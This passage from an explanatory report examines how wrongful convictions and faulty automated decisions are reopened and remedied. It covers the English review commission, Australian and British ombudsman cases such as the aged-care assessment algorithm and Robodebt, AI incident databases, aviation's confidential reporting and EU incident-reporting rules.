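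A unit also lasts only as long as the elected prosecutor wants it. In its 2024 report, the registry noted that Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, which all had active units, had just elected new head prosecutors, and that it was unclear whether the growth in exonerations would continue. The low total for 2025 may be an early sign that it won't, but the count is incomplete, and large clusters of drug cases make it vary widely from year to year.

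Creating a separate agency does not remove the political risk. In April 2025 North Carolina's Senate approved a budget that would have abolished the commission. On the same day, judges exonerated Clarence Roberts, whose case the commission had investigated. One senator argued that prisoners had enough help from the courts and outside organisations, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *June 2025 Newsletter* (2025). The commission's record is strong evidence against this. In 80% of its exonerations, other agencies had said that the evidence was missing or destroyed, and in 30 cases its staff found evidence or files after earlier searches, some ordered by courts, had failed. The commission survived, and the North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) renamed it the Postconviction Review Commission, a name it had requested as a better description of its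 neutral role.

Innocence organisations don't depend on elections, but they can take very few cases. The Innocence Project has helped to free or clear more than 250 people in over three decades, and a smaller group, the Tennessee Innocence Project (2026), reports ten exonerations since 2019. The Innocence Project has begun using software that transcribes handwritten letters and sorts case files, so staff can reply sooner. This should speed up the first reading, but staff still have to find witnesses and go to court.

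### Failures of the English commission

The CCRC is independent of prosecutors and has a statutory right to see public files, yet it failed badly in the case of Andrew Malkinson, who served 17 years for a rape he did not commit. The commission rejected his first two applications despite new DNA evidence, according to New Law Journal's *Justice system must learn from Malkinson* (2024), and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction only after a third. The case and a critical report from a parliamentary committee led the commission's chair and chief executive to resign.

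The commission had an earlier warning in another DNA case, when it also referred a man named Nealon only after he reapplied twice. It exists to correct other people's errors, but it has since searched for any review of similar cases after it found this error of its own, and concluded that it never carried one out.

It is now doing so. Staff identified 5,695 old applications from people convicted of rape or murder before 2016 and set aside the 55% in which nobody disputed who the offender was. They are examining the remaining 2,553 for chances to use modern forensic tests. By March 2026 they had completed 728, of which 69 led to further inquiries and three produced new forensic evidence, some of it supporting the original conviction. At the planned rate of 400 to 600 cases a year, they will finish in about 2030. Most of the 69 inquiries could still produce results, and even a low yield may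 justify the review because one wrongful murder conviction can mean decades in prison.

In January 2026 HMCPSI, the inspectorate that normally examines prosecutors, carried out the first outside inspection of casework in the commission's nearly 30-year history. Its report, *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework* (2026), found sound recommendations in all 60 cases sampled. It also found long delays, pointless lines of enquiry and very little checking of the quality of decisions, and made 34 recommendations of its own.

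The inspection did not reassure critics. It left out the most complex cases, and only six of its 60 cases involved multiple issues, according to The Justice Gap's *Scepticism over ‘limited’ CPS inspection of CCRC* (2026). The commission had invited the inspectors and paid the £75,000 bill. Dennis Eady, who runs Cardiff University's innocence project, compared choosing a prosecution inspectorate to asking river polluters to check on an agency responsible for clean water.

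The sample was also too small to reliably find rare errors. If 5% of the commission's recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in 20. A 5% error rate across the 1,463 cases the commission completed last year would mean about 73 wrong outcomes. So the inspection is decent evidence that the commission does not routinely get simple cases wrong, but it cannot rule out another failure like the Malkinson case.

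The CCRC's legal test may be part of the problem. New Law Journal's *Overhaul of CCRC part of wide-ranging changes suggested for appeals* (2025) reports that the Law Commission heard "persuasive evidence" that asking what an appeal court would do leads staff to investigate too narrowly. In The Justice Gap's *Former CCRC chair says problem isn’t controversial referral test* (2026), a former chair calls the proposed change to the test "a distraction" and blames an inconsistent Court of Appeal. These explanations could both be right, because a body that predicts what a court will do takes on the court's faults, including any narrowness. A reviewer of AI decisions would have the same problem if they asked whether the company would be likely to reverse its decision.

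### What carries over to AI decisions

The most useful idea to borrow is that new evidence can reopen a closed decision, however old, including evidence about the method used to reach it. Scott Minton spent 30 years in prison in Tennessee after a mistaken identification and a false confession. A judge overturned his conviction in December 2024 because research since the trial had changed what experts know about both. By the same reasoning, if an audit shows that a credit model underrates people with housing vouchers, the audit should count as new evidence for every voucher holder the model rejected, including those who lost an appeal.

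An automatic trigger would help people who never hear about the audit. On 30 November 2026 the CCRC announced that a court had quashed the convictions of two men whom a corrupt policeman, Derek Ridgewell, had helped to convict in January 1972, when they were 17 and 18 (CCRC, *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer*). *Trew's Law* (Akoo, 2026) sets out a charity's proposal for an independent review of past cases whenever a police officer goes to prison, so that victims don't have to fight for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring companies that withdraw a model because of a fault to review the model's past decisions.

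Reopening a decision requires records. Hemme's lawyers had to work without the physical evidence, and the Law Commission has proposed a national archive to store evidence from trials. Keeping records of an AI decision is much easier than storing physical evidence for 40 years, though to protect privacy a law would have to specify what to keep and for how long.

Investigators also need independence and the power to demand files. The CCRC can demand them from both public and private bodies. For AI decisions, the power over private bodies matters more, because a company often owns the model. Investigators also need to be able to deal with people directly, since fewer than 7% of the CCRC's applicants have a lawyer. The commission is testing early conversations with applicants who don't have one, by phone, video or in person, to find out what their cases are about before it investigates.

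A public register of corrected errors would be useful even though it could not measure the error rate. The American registry records the causes of each wrongful conviction, so reformers can see that misconduct, mistaken witnesses and bad forensic evidence recur. In Indiana, the Innocence Project helped win a law on identifications that, among other things, bars police from putting someone in a lineup based only on a facial recognition match.

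North Carolina's standard of proof for innocence claims is a poor model for reviewing AI decisions. Its judges require clear and convincing evidence of innocence, and in 2022 they refused to clear four men whose cases the state's innocence commission had sent forward. Three years later another judge overturned the convictions through an ordinary motion that drew partly on the commission's investigation, and that ruling is now under appeal. DNA can sometimes prove innocence, but nobody can prove that a refused borrower would have repaid, so a similar standard would deny redress to almost everyone the model had wrongly rejected. There is also less reason to protect an AI decision from challenge than a conviction, because the person affected has usually not had a trial, a lawyer or a chance to answer the evidence.

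Cost is the largest difference. The CCRC spends about £7,200 on each case it completes, and North Carolina's commission spends nearly $6,800 on each claim it receives. That is a small sum for reviewing a murder conviction but far too much for reviewing a £60 refund. If a company made a million automated decisions and 1% of the people affected asked for a review, those reviews would cost £72 million at the CCRC's rate.

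For most small decisions, then, the better model is the matching exercise in Harris County or the mass dismissal in Massachusetts, with individual investigation only where the stakes are high. Once a company has found a wrong rule or a corrupted data field, it can run the corrected version over every stored application in a few hours, while no court could retry 20,000 people that quickly. But rerunning the software won't find a detective's misuse of a match or a fact that was never in the file, so someone has to investigate those errors.

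## What can an ombudsman do about an automated decision?

An ombudsman investigates complaints for free and collects the evidence, whereas a court relies mostly on what the two sides present. Someone complaining about a stopped benefit or a refused loan therefore does not need to know whether the fault lay in her file, the model or the rule. Most ombudsmen who oversee government can only recommend a remedy, but some who cover private companies can order one.

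### Powers over public bodies

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which oversees federal agencies, has strong powers to investigate. The Ombudsman Act 1976, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), lets the office demand documents, question witnesses, enter premises and get remote access to records. The office can also refer some questions to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

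The Commonwealth Ombudsman cannot change a decision. If it concludes that an agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, it can recommend a remedy and ask the agency to say by a set date what it will do. If the agency does too little, the ombudsman can report to the prime minister and then to Parliament. Its recommendations can also go beyond the individual complaint. The ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* describes a man who complained about how the Department of Home Affairs handled visas for himself and his family. The ombudsman recommended that the department check whether it had enough safeguards on automated decisions in general.

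The office can also start an investigation without a complaint. An internal guide, released as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *FOI 2026 80099*, reserves these "own motion" investigations for serious and systemic problems. One of them examined software that cancelled jobseekers' benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* and Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* both report that the agencies had not updated their systems after the law changed. According to Austaxpolicy's summary, the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. A jobseeker would have had trouble discovering this alone, because her letter would have looked like everyone else's. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) says the employment department accepted the recommendations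 addressed to it in a second report on the same software.

Agencies usually accept the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations. The office's *Did they do what they said they would* (2022) followed up 77 recommendations from earlier reports. Agencies had accepted 73 and had at least partly carried out 92% of those (about 67). "Partly" may cover a good deal of unfinished work, and agencies can rewrite a letter more easily than they can pay thousands of people. The office's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) found that four agencies had handled financial remedies unfairly and had failed to correct large-scale errors on their own initiative.

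### An algorithm that assessors cannot override

The office's largest recent test concerns home care for older Australians. An assessor visits or phones an older person, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets her funding level, and another sets her priority, which affects how long she waits. The assessor cannot change either result, so these are automated decisions even though a trained person collects the information.

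The tool uses no machine learning. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a rules-based algorithm, and the health department insists that it is not AI. The tool is based on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that experts can disagree about these estimates and that the tool combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate. If each one misjudged a person 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong for 43% of people. Many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out. But nobody has studied how well the results predict the care people go on to need.

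Assessors were originally going to be able to override the tool. Under guidance from May 2025, they could accept or adjust its results, and the software had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare (2025). Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025. The tool became mandatory on 1 November without the override.

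Complaints soon followed. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him. The tool also repeatedly underestimated the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move and swallow within months. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that people asked for 989 reviews in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finished 606 of the 989 reviews.

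| Outcome of review | Requests | Share of those finished |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Other outcomes | 65 | 11% |

The department could report a reversal rate of 22%, but it changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either upheld or changed. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret because people may have given up, died, or got what they wanted from a new assessment.

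As with insurance appeals, these figures don't measure the error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. Publicity probably caused some of the rise in requests.

### The October 2026 report

When the ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, critics said the inquiry was too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office would examine complaints about the tool but not the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity that supports people with motor neurone disease, worried in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the inquiry would miss the central problem. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome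 Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), but also wanted human oversight and accessible reviews.

The ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers turned into funding levels. The ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

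The critics were partly right about the inquiry's scope. The ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody knows whether the tool is wrong for one person in a hundred or one in five. It could have drawn a random sample of assessments and asked experienced assessors to set a funding level for each without seeing the algorithm's answer. That would have required clinical expertise, which an office specialising in fair administration may not have had.

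The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, probably because officials had tested the questions but not the final rules for turning answers into funding amounts.

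The department's better argument is that discretion makes decisions inconsistent. Aged-care funding is limited, and if one assessor overrides generously and another never does, two people with the same needs will get different amounts. This is a real problem, but the department could reduce it by requiring a written reason for every override and checking a sample. It could also use the overrides to find where the rules fail. If assessors kept raising the priority of people with motor neurone disease, for example, the department would know which rule to rewrite.

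The ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, in effect declining it, and pointed to a narrower process it already had for complex cases. An ombudsman that can only recommend cannot make the department accept, so the matter goes back to Parliament.

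### Parliament and the government respond

Parliament had already been arguing about the tool for months. On 9 February 2026, Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", but on 3 June the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

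The Senate then voted for a bill to restore the override, with support from the conservative Coalition, the Greens and an independent senator, David Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that they believed underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could get a backdated reassessment. Backdating would help people who never complained, as long as they heard about it and asked. The bill would not let assessors lower results that were too generous, so overrides could only increase spending, which may help explain the government's resistance. Aged Care Insite reported that the bill had stalled by August, after the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate.

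The government offered a smaller change, an escalation pathway that at first let assessors correct the information entered into the tool, while the algorithm still set the funding. It has also promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed a plan to give the final decision to the "System Governor", a role the law assigns to the head of the health department.

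This should help someone whose illness the rules did not anticipate, but it would do much less about a systematic error. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may set funding lower across the board than experts would. If so, the people it underfunds are the ordinary cases and would not qualify as exceptions. Finding them will depend more on the government's announced independent review of the two algorithms, which should report in the first half of 2027. The review will be most useful if it compares the algorithms with experienced assessors, which the ombudsman did not do.

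### The 2017 inquiry into Robodebt

Robodebt, another scheme built on simple rules, is an awkward comparison for the ombudsman as well as the government. It used averaged annual income to demand repayments from people who had received benefits. After complaints surged, the ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017. The ombudsman criticised confusing letters and poor help for people trying to find old payslips, and recommended improvements to both, but also said the debts were accurate based on the information the department had.

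That statement was misleading even if literally true. The department often had only a yearly total, while the law based benefits on fortnightly earnings, so a correct calculation could still produce a debt the person did not owe. The report also left open whether the method was lawful. The government could then cite an independent report to defend the scheme, and it kept raising debts by averaging until November 2019.

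A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It concluded that the two departments responsible had misled the ombudsman about the scheme's legal basis, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Officials had also supplied wording that appeared in the ombudsman's report. The commission recommended that the law require agency heads to help the ombudsman's investigations as best they can, and that the ombudsman's office log its communications with the agencies it investigates.

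In the Robodebt case, the ombudsman's strong powers over documents were not enough, because the office still relied on the departments to explain what the documents meant. An investigator can guard against this by asking for the original legal advice and taking an unresolved legal question to someone outside the agency. Recalculating a sample of decisions from the raw records also helps. Doing this for a few dozen Robodebt debts, using fortnightly payslips, would have shown that something was badly wrong.

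The office has since become more willing to confront agencies, as its finding on the unlawful benefit cancellations shows. In the aged-care report, it was careful not to vouch for results it had not tested, so the department cannot cite the report as proof that the algorithm works.

The Royal Commission made two broader recommendations about automation. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation, and public access to the rules and algorithms, and that a new or existing body should monitor and audit automated decisions. The ombudsman found that the aged-care system complied with neither recommendation. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 to put both into law, because the government had still not committed to doing so three years after they were made.

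### Binding decisions in British finance

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, unlike the Australian office, can make binding decisions. It handles complaints against banks, insurers, lenders and other financial firms, which fund it through levies and case fees. The firm normally gets eight weeks to respond before the service steps in. An ombudsman's final decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

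Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case. The ombudsman takes into account the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice, but can find for a customer whose claim a court would have rejected. The customer does not have to show that AI was involved or identify which part of a model went wrong.

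For example, a bank's monitoring software may flag a customer's account, and the bank may then record her as a suspected fraudster in a database it shares with other firms. This fraud marker can make it hard for her to open an account anywhere. If she complains, an ombudsman generally expects the bank to support the marker with clear evidence, and a software alert alone is unlikely to be enough. In effect the bank has to justify its decision, which is close to the shift in the burden of proof that campaigners want in the courts. If it can't, the ombudsman can order it to remove the marker and pay compensation.

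Loan refusals are harder to challenge. Ombudsmen usually accept that a lender may choose its own lending criteria, so they are more likely to help a borrower who was rejected because of an error in their file than one whose file was accurate but who was rejected because the lender used a poor model.

| | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Australian federal agencies | UK financial firms |
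| Can investigate without a complaint | Yes | No |
| Standard | Whether the agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly | What is fair and reasonable in the case |
| Outcome | Recommendation | Binding decision, if the customer accepts |
| Other people with the same problem | Can recommend changes for everyone | Can order remedies only for the complainant |

The last row shows the British scheme's main weakness for AI decisions. If a faulty model leads a lender to refuse 5,000 people and 20 of them complain, ombudsmen can correct only those 20 decisions. They can alert the financial regulator, but they cannot order the lender to fix the model or reopen the other 4,980 cases. Awards are also capped. The limit rose to £445,000 in April 2025 for recent events, though few disputes over automated decisions would come near it.

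The service received about 306,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025, but it is hard to say how many concerned AI, because its regular statistics group complaints by product and firm, and many customers would not know whether software had made the decision. The service could ask firms in every case whether an automated system had contributed to the decision, and publish the answers. This would cost little and could reveal a faulty model much sooner.

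The fairness test may also become narrower. Firms complain that it is unpredictable, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed that firms that follow the regulator's rules should be treated as having acted fairly. This would give firms more certainty. But if the rules include few requirements for a model's accuracy, a lender could follow them all and still wrongly refuse people, who could no longer rely on a more flexible test.

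### People with no ombudsman

The European Ombudsman oversees only the EU's institutions, so it cannot take a complaint about a national benefits agency or a private lender. In October 2026 it issued a decision on the use of AI in evaluating bids for EU funding.

Users of online platforms often have no ombudsman to complain to. If a platform's software wrongly closes the account a small trader uses to reach her customers, she can appeal to the platform, but if that fails, court may be her only option. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, does not settle individual complaints. Australia's competition regulator recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms in 2019. EU law instead lets users take disputes to certified private bodies.

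Some people propose a dedicated AI ombudsman to fill such gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that the government explore the idea. People would have a single place to complain, with staff who know how to test a model. Those staff might also notice that one provider's product was causing complaints against several banks, landlords and employers, while existing offices would each see only a few of those complaints.

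An ombudsman limited to AI would have difficulty deciding which cases to take. Australia's health department says its aged-care tool is not AI, and Robodebt was little more than arithmetic, so the office might have had to turn away complaints about both, or spend months arguing about definitions. People also have to know that software was involved before they can choose the right office, and most of those arrested in Miami after a facial recognition search did not know. Even with a clear remit, investigators would need more than technical skill. To decide whether someone should get more home care, they would need to understand aged care and the law on it, which existing offices already do.

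Strengthening existing ombudsmen seems better than creating new ones, except where none exists, as for online platforms. A shared technical team could reconstruct decisions and test models for all of them, and pool their complaints to find faults that affect several sectors. The Royal Commission's proposal is compatible with this, since it would allow an existing body to audit automated decisions. The main risk is that governments would give ombudsmen the extra work without the money to hire specialists.

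The arguments for and against also giving public-sector ombudsmen binding powers are more evenly balanced. Elected governments answer to Parliament for how they spend public money, and an office that could order large payments would probably face more litigation and become slower and more formal. But without such powers, the aged-care department could set aside the central recommendation of a six-month investigation simply by noting it. English law has a useful middle position. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that a minister who rejects a parliamentary ombudsman's finding of maladministration must have cogent reasons, which a court can examine. Extending that rule to recommendations, with a deadline for the reply, would leave the decision with the government but make it explain the decision to the people affected.

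## What do incident databases contribute?

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI across industries and countries, whereas an ombudsman sees only the complaints that reach one office. In principle, a database could therefore show that the same product keeps causing the same harm. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend heavily on news coverage, and neither investigates cases or obtains remedies.

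### How the two databases work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors review it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrongful arrest after a false face match qualifies as an incident. A demonstration that someone could trick a model does not, so editors file it as an "issue", their category for hazards not linked to a known event.

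Each incident gets a number, and later articles about the same event go under that number. A lawsuit or fine that follows an incident therefore counts as another report on it, not as a new incident. If the same system causes similar harm in a separate event for similar reasons, editors can record a "variant". The numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Language models help by sorting the database's reports into five sets of categories, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes.

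At the OECD, software does nearly all the work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could.
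3. The models classify each article separately, and if most articles disagree with the event's label, the label changes.
4. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries to decide whether it is a duplicate.

The monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, according to the OECD. That is about eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because the monitor also counts hazards and partly because software can process far more news than a few editors can read.

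The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably appear as a separate event. This seriously limits its use for studying redress, since a settlement or refund usually comes months or years after the harm. The software also makes obvious mistakes. The summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* describes three wrongful arrests, but the software labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

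### One arrest in both records

On 14 July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in Fargo had reportedly relied on a facial recognition match. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail before her lawyer produced records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The left-hand column comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1416* (2026), and the right-hand column from the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026).

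| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Angela Lipps | "a Tennessee grandmother" |
| Date of entry | 14 July 2025, the day of her arrest | 11 May 2026 |
| Police force | Fargo | Not named |
| Developer of the software | Not named | Not named |
| Other cases in the same summary | None | A Baltimore student whom an AI camera system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun |
| Her claim for damages | An attached article reports that she sued for $10 million | Not in the summary |

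The human-edited record is much better, although one of its eight attached articles is about layoffs in Kenya and is apparently unrelated to Lipps. According to MPR News (2026), police in neighbouring West Fargo had shared the link to Lipps with Fargo at its request. West Fargo detectives had decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Neither summary includes this information, which would matter to anyone investigating the error. Fargo's police chief promised training on facial recognition results but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still active.

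The databases can also give different dates for the same event. The AI Incident Database dates the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, to June 2021. OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) is dated April 2026, close to when the press covered it. Anyone counting wrongful arrests by year would get a different trend from each database.

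The number of incidents in a database doesn't show how many people AI has harmed, because one entry can cover many people. *Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database covers at least eight people from the Washington Post's investigation of facial recognition. Another entry covers more than 8,000 users whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake.

### What the news leaves out

News outlets will cover a grandmother jailed for a crime in a state she has never visited, but not a refused loan, even if the same fault led the lender to refuse thousands of others. A reporter also needs a source who knows that software was involved, and most people who are refused a loan don't know that. For the article to reach an incident database, somebody then has to submit it or a news service has to pick it up.

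The latest entries fit this pattern. Of the 148 incidents that editors added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence. Only eight fell under public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, and one of those was a military strike. Another five fell under employment, pricing and profiling. Yet private Medicare plans alone may wrongly refuse hundreds of thousands of requests for care in a year, though that estimate includes refusals made without software.

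Atherton warns against reading these groups of incidents as measures of how often harm occurs. A cluster from Kosovo, for example, appeared because he chose to search local coverage there. The cluster also suggests that a deliberate search can find cases the international press missed.

The database's rules make systematic errors harder to record. Editors classify a wrongful decision about an identifiable person or group as an incident, but a study that finds only a statistical pattern as an issue. An audit showing that a model underrates people with housing vouchers might therefore not count as an incident until someone identified specific refusals. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may underrepresent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than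 750 incidents and finds that some uncertainty about cause and severity is unavoidable, even when there is a clear event.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after the harm in all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from a developer or deployer, but most were reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or quotes that journalists had obtained. Only five were official statements that companies had volunteered, and in these the companies promised improvement without explaining what would change.

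Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and used the system made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a tagged response. However, the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from people such as parents and legislators, so they are evidence of public anger rather than of anyone accepting responsibility.

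When governments used a known company's system, most responses came through existing channels such as courts and public-sector research. For example, a lawsuit led to Detroit's new rules on facial recognition. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals do. These findings are consistent with how rarely recorded incidents end in compensation.

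The records are more useful for finding cases than for counting them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system, found by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition" and combining the results with other sources. Organisations resisted with tactics such as denying responsibility, playing down the harm and delaying, and the challengers' successes were often partial or reversible. A lawyer with one client could use such cases to find other people with the same problem, or to argue that a company should have known about a risk. But this works much better when the record names the product, which the Lipps entry does not.

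### Confidential reporting in aviation

The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation. According to the database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 because of decades of improvements in safety systems and training. Accident investigators contributed by publishing detailed findings on crashes. Aviation also has a confidential reporting system for mistakes that do not end in a crash.

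The American system grew out of a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a reporting scheme, and in 1976 NASA took over running it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It works as follows:

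1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. The FAA may not use the report to punish that person, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It will also normally waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days.
3. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details.
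4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or manufacturer. It also publishes reports in a database and a newsletter, so pilots at other airlines can learn from them.

Several conditions make this work. Pilots usually notice when they have nearly hit something, and they have a strong personal interest in preventing the next crash. The waiver gives them another reason to report, and NASA has no power to punish them. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's warning is useful to many others.

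Most of these conditions are missing in AI. A loan officer who refuses a good borrower never finds out the refusal was a mistake, and may lose nothing by it. Most staff who use AI have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend, and no equivalent of NASA receives their reports. Two lenders may also use the same model with different data and thresholds, so a warning from one may not apply to the other.

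Still, some employees do see errors and have nowhere safe to report them. One was the detective in Reno who testified that she had been ordered not to write a report about a wrongful arrest. A confidential channel for people like her seems worth having, but unlike the aviation model, it should keep the case number while concealing who made the report. NASA can safely delete identifying details because a near miss usually has no victim to compensate. If an analyst deleted them from a report about a wrongly stopped benefit, nobody could find the claimant.

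### Mandatory reports

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. The main European duty is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

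- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach across several EU countries. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem. Deployers who discover a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

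According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the 2026 amendments moved the main deadline for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were probably postponed too, so most providers are unlikely to have to report incidents before December 2027.

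Even then, many wrong decisions will not qualify. Hiring software that rejects people because of their age probably would, since it breaches discrimination law. A missed payment wrongly recorded in one borrower's file is much harder to fit into the definition. Providers may also not hear about errors, because rejected applicants complain to the deployer, if they complain at all. It can be unclear whether larger incidents qualify, too. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

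American state laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover catastrophic risks, so a wrongly refused flat or loan would not count. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's similar law allows 72 hours. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, was more relevant to individual decisions. It gave deployers 90 days to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a high-risk system had caused discrimination, but the legislature delayed the law before this duty took effect.

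### From a report to a remedy

Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the person harmed about the incident or compensate them. A provider could report a discriminatory hiring tool on time and fix it without anyone informing the rejected applicants.

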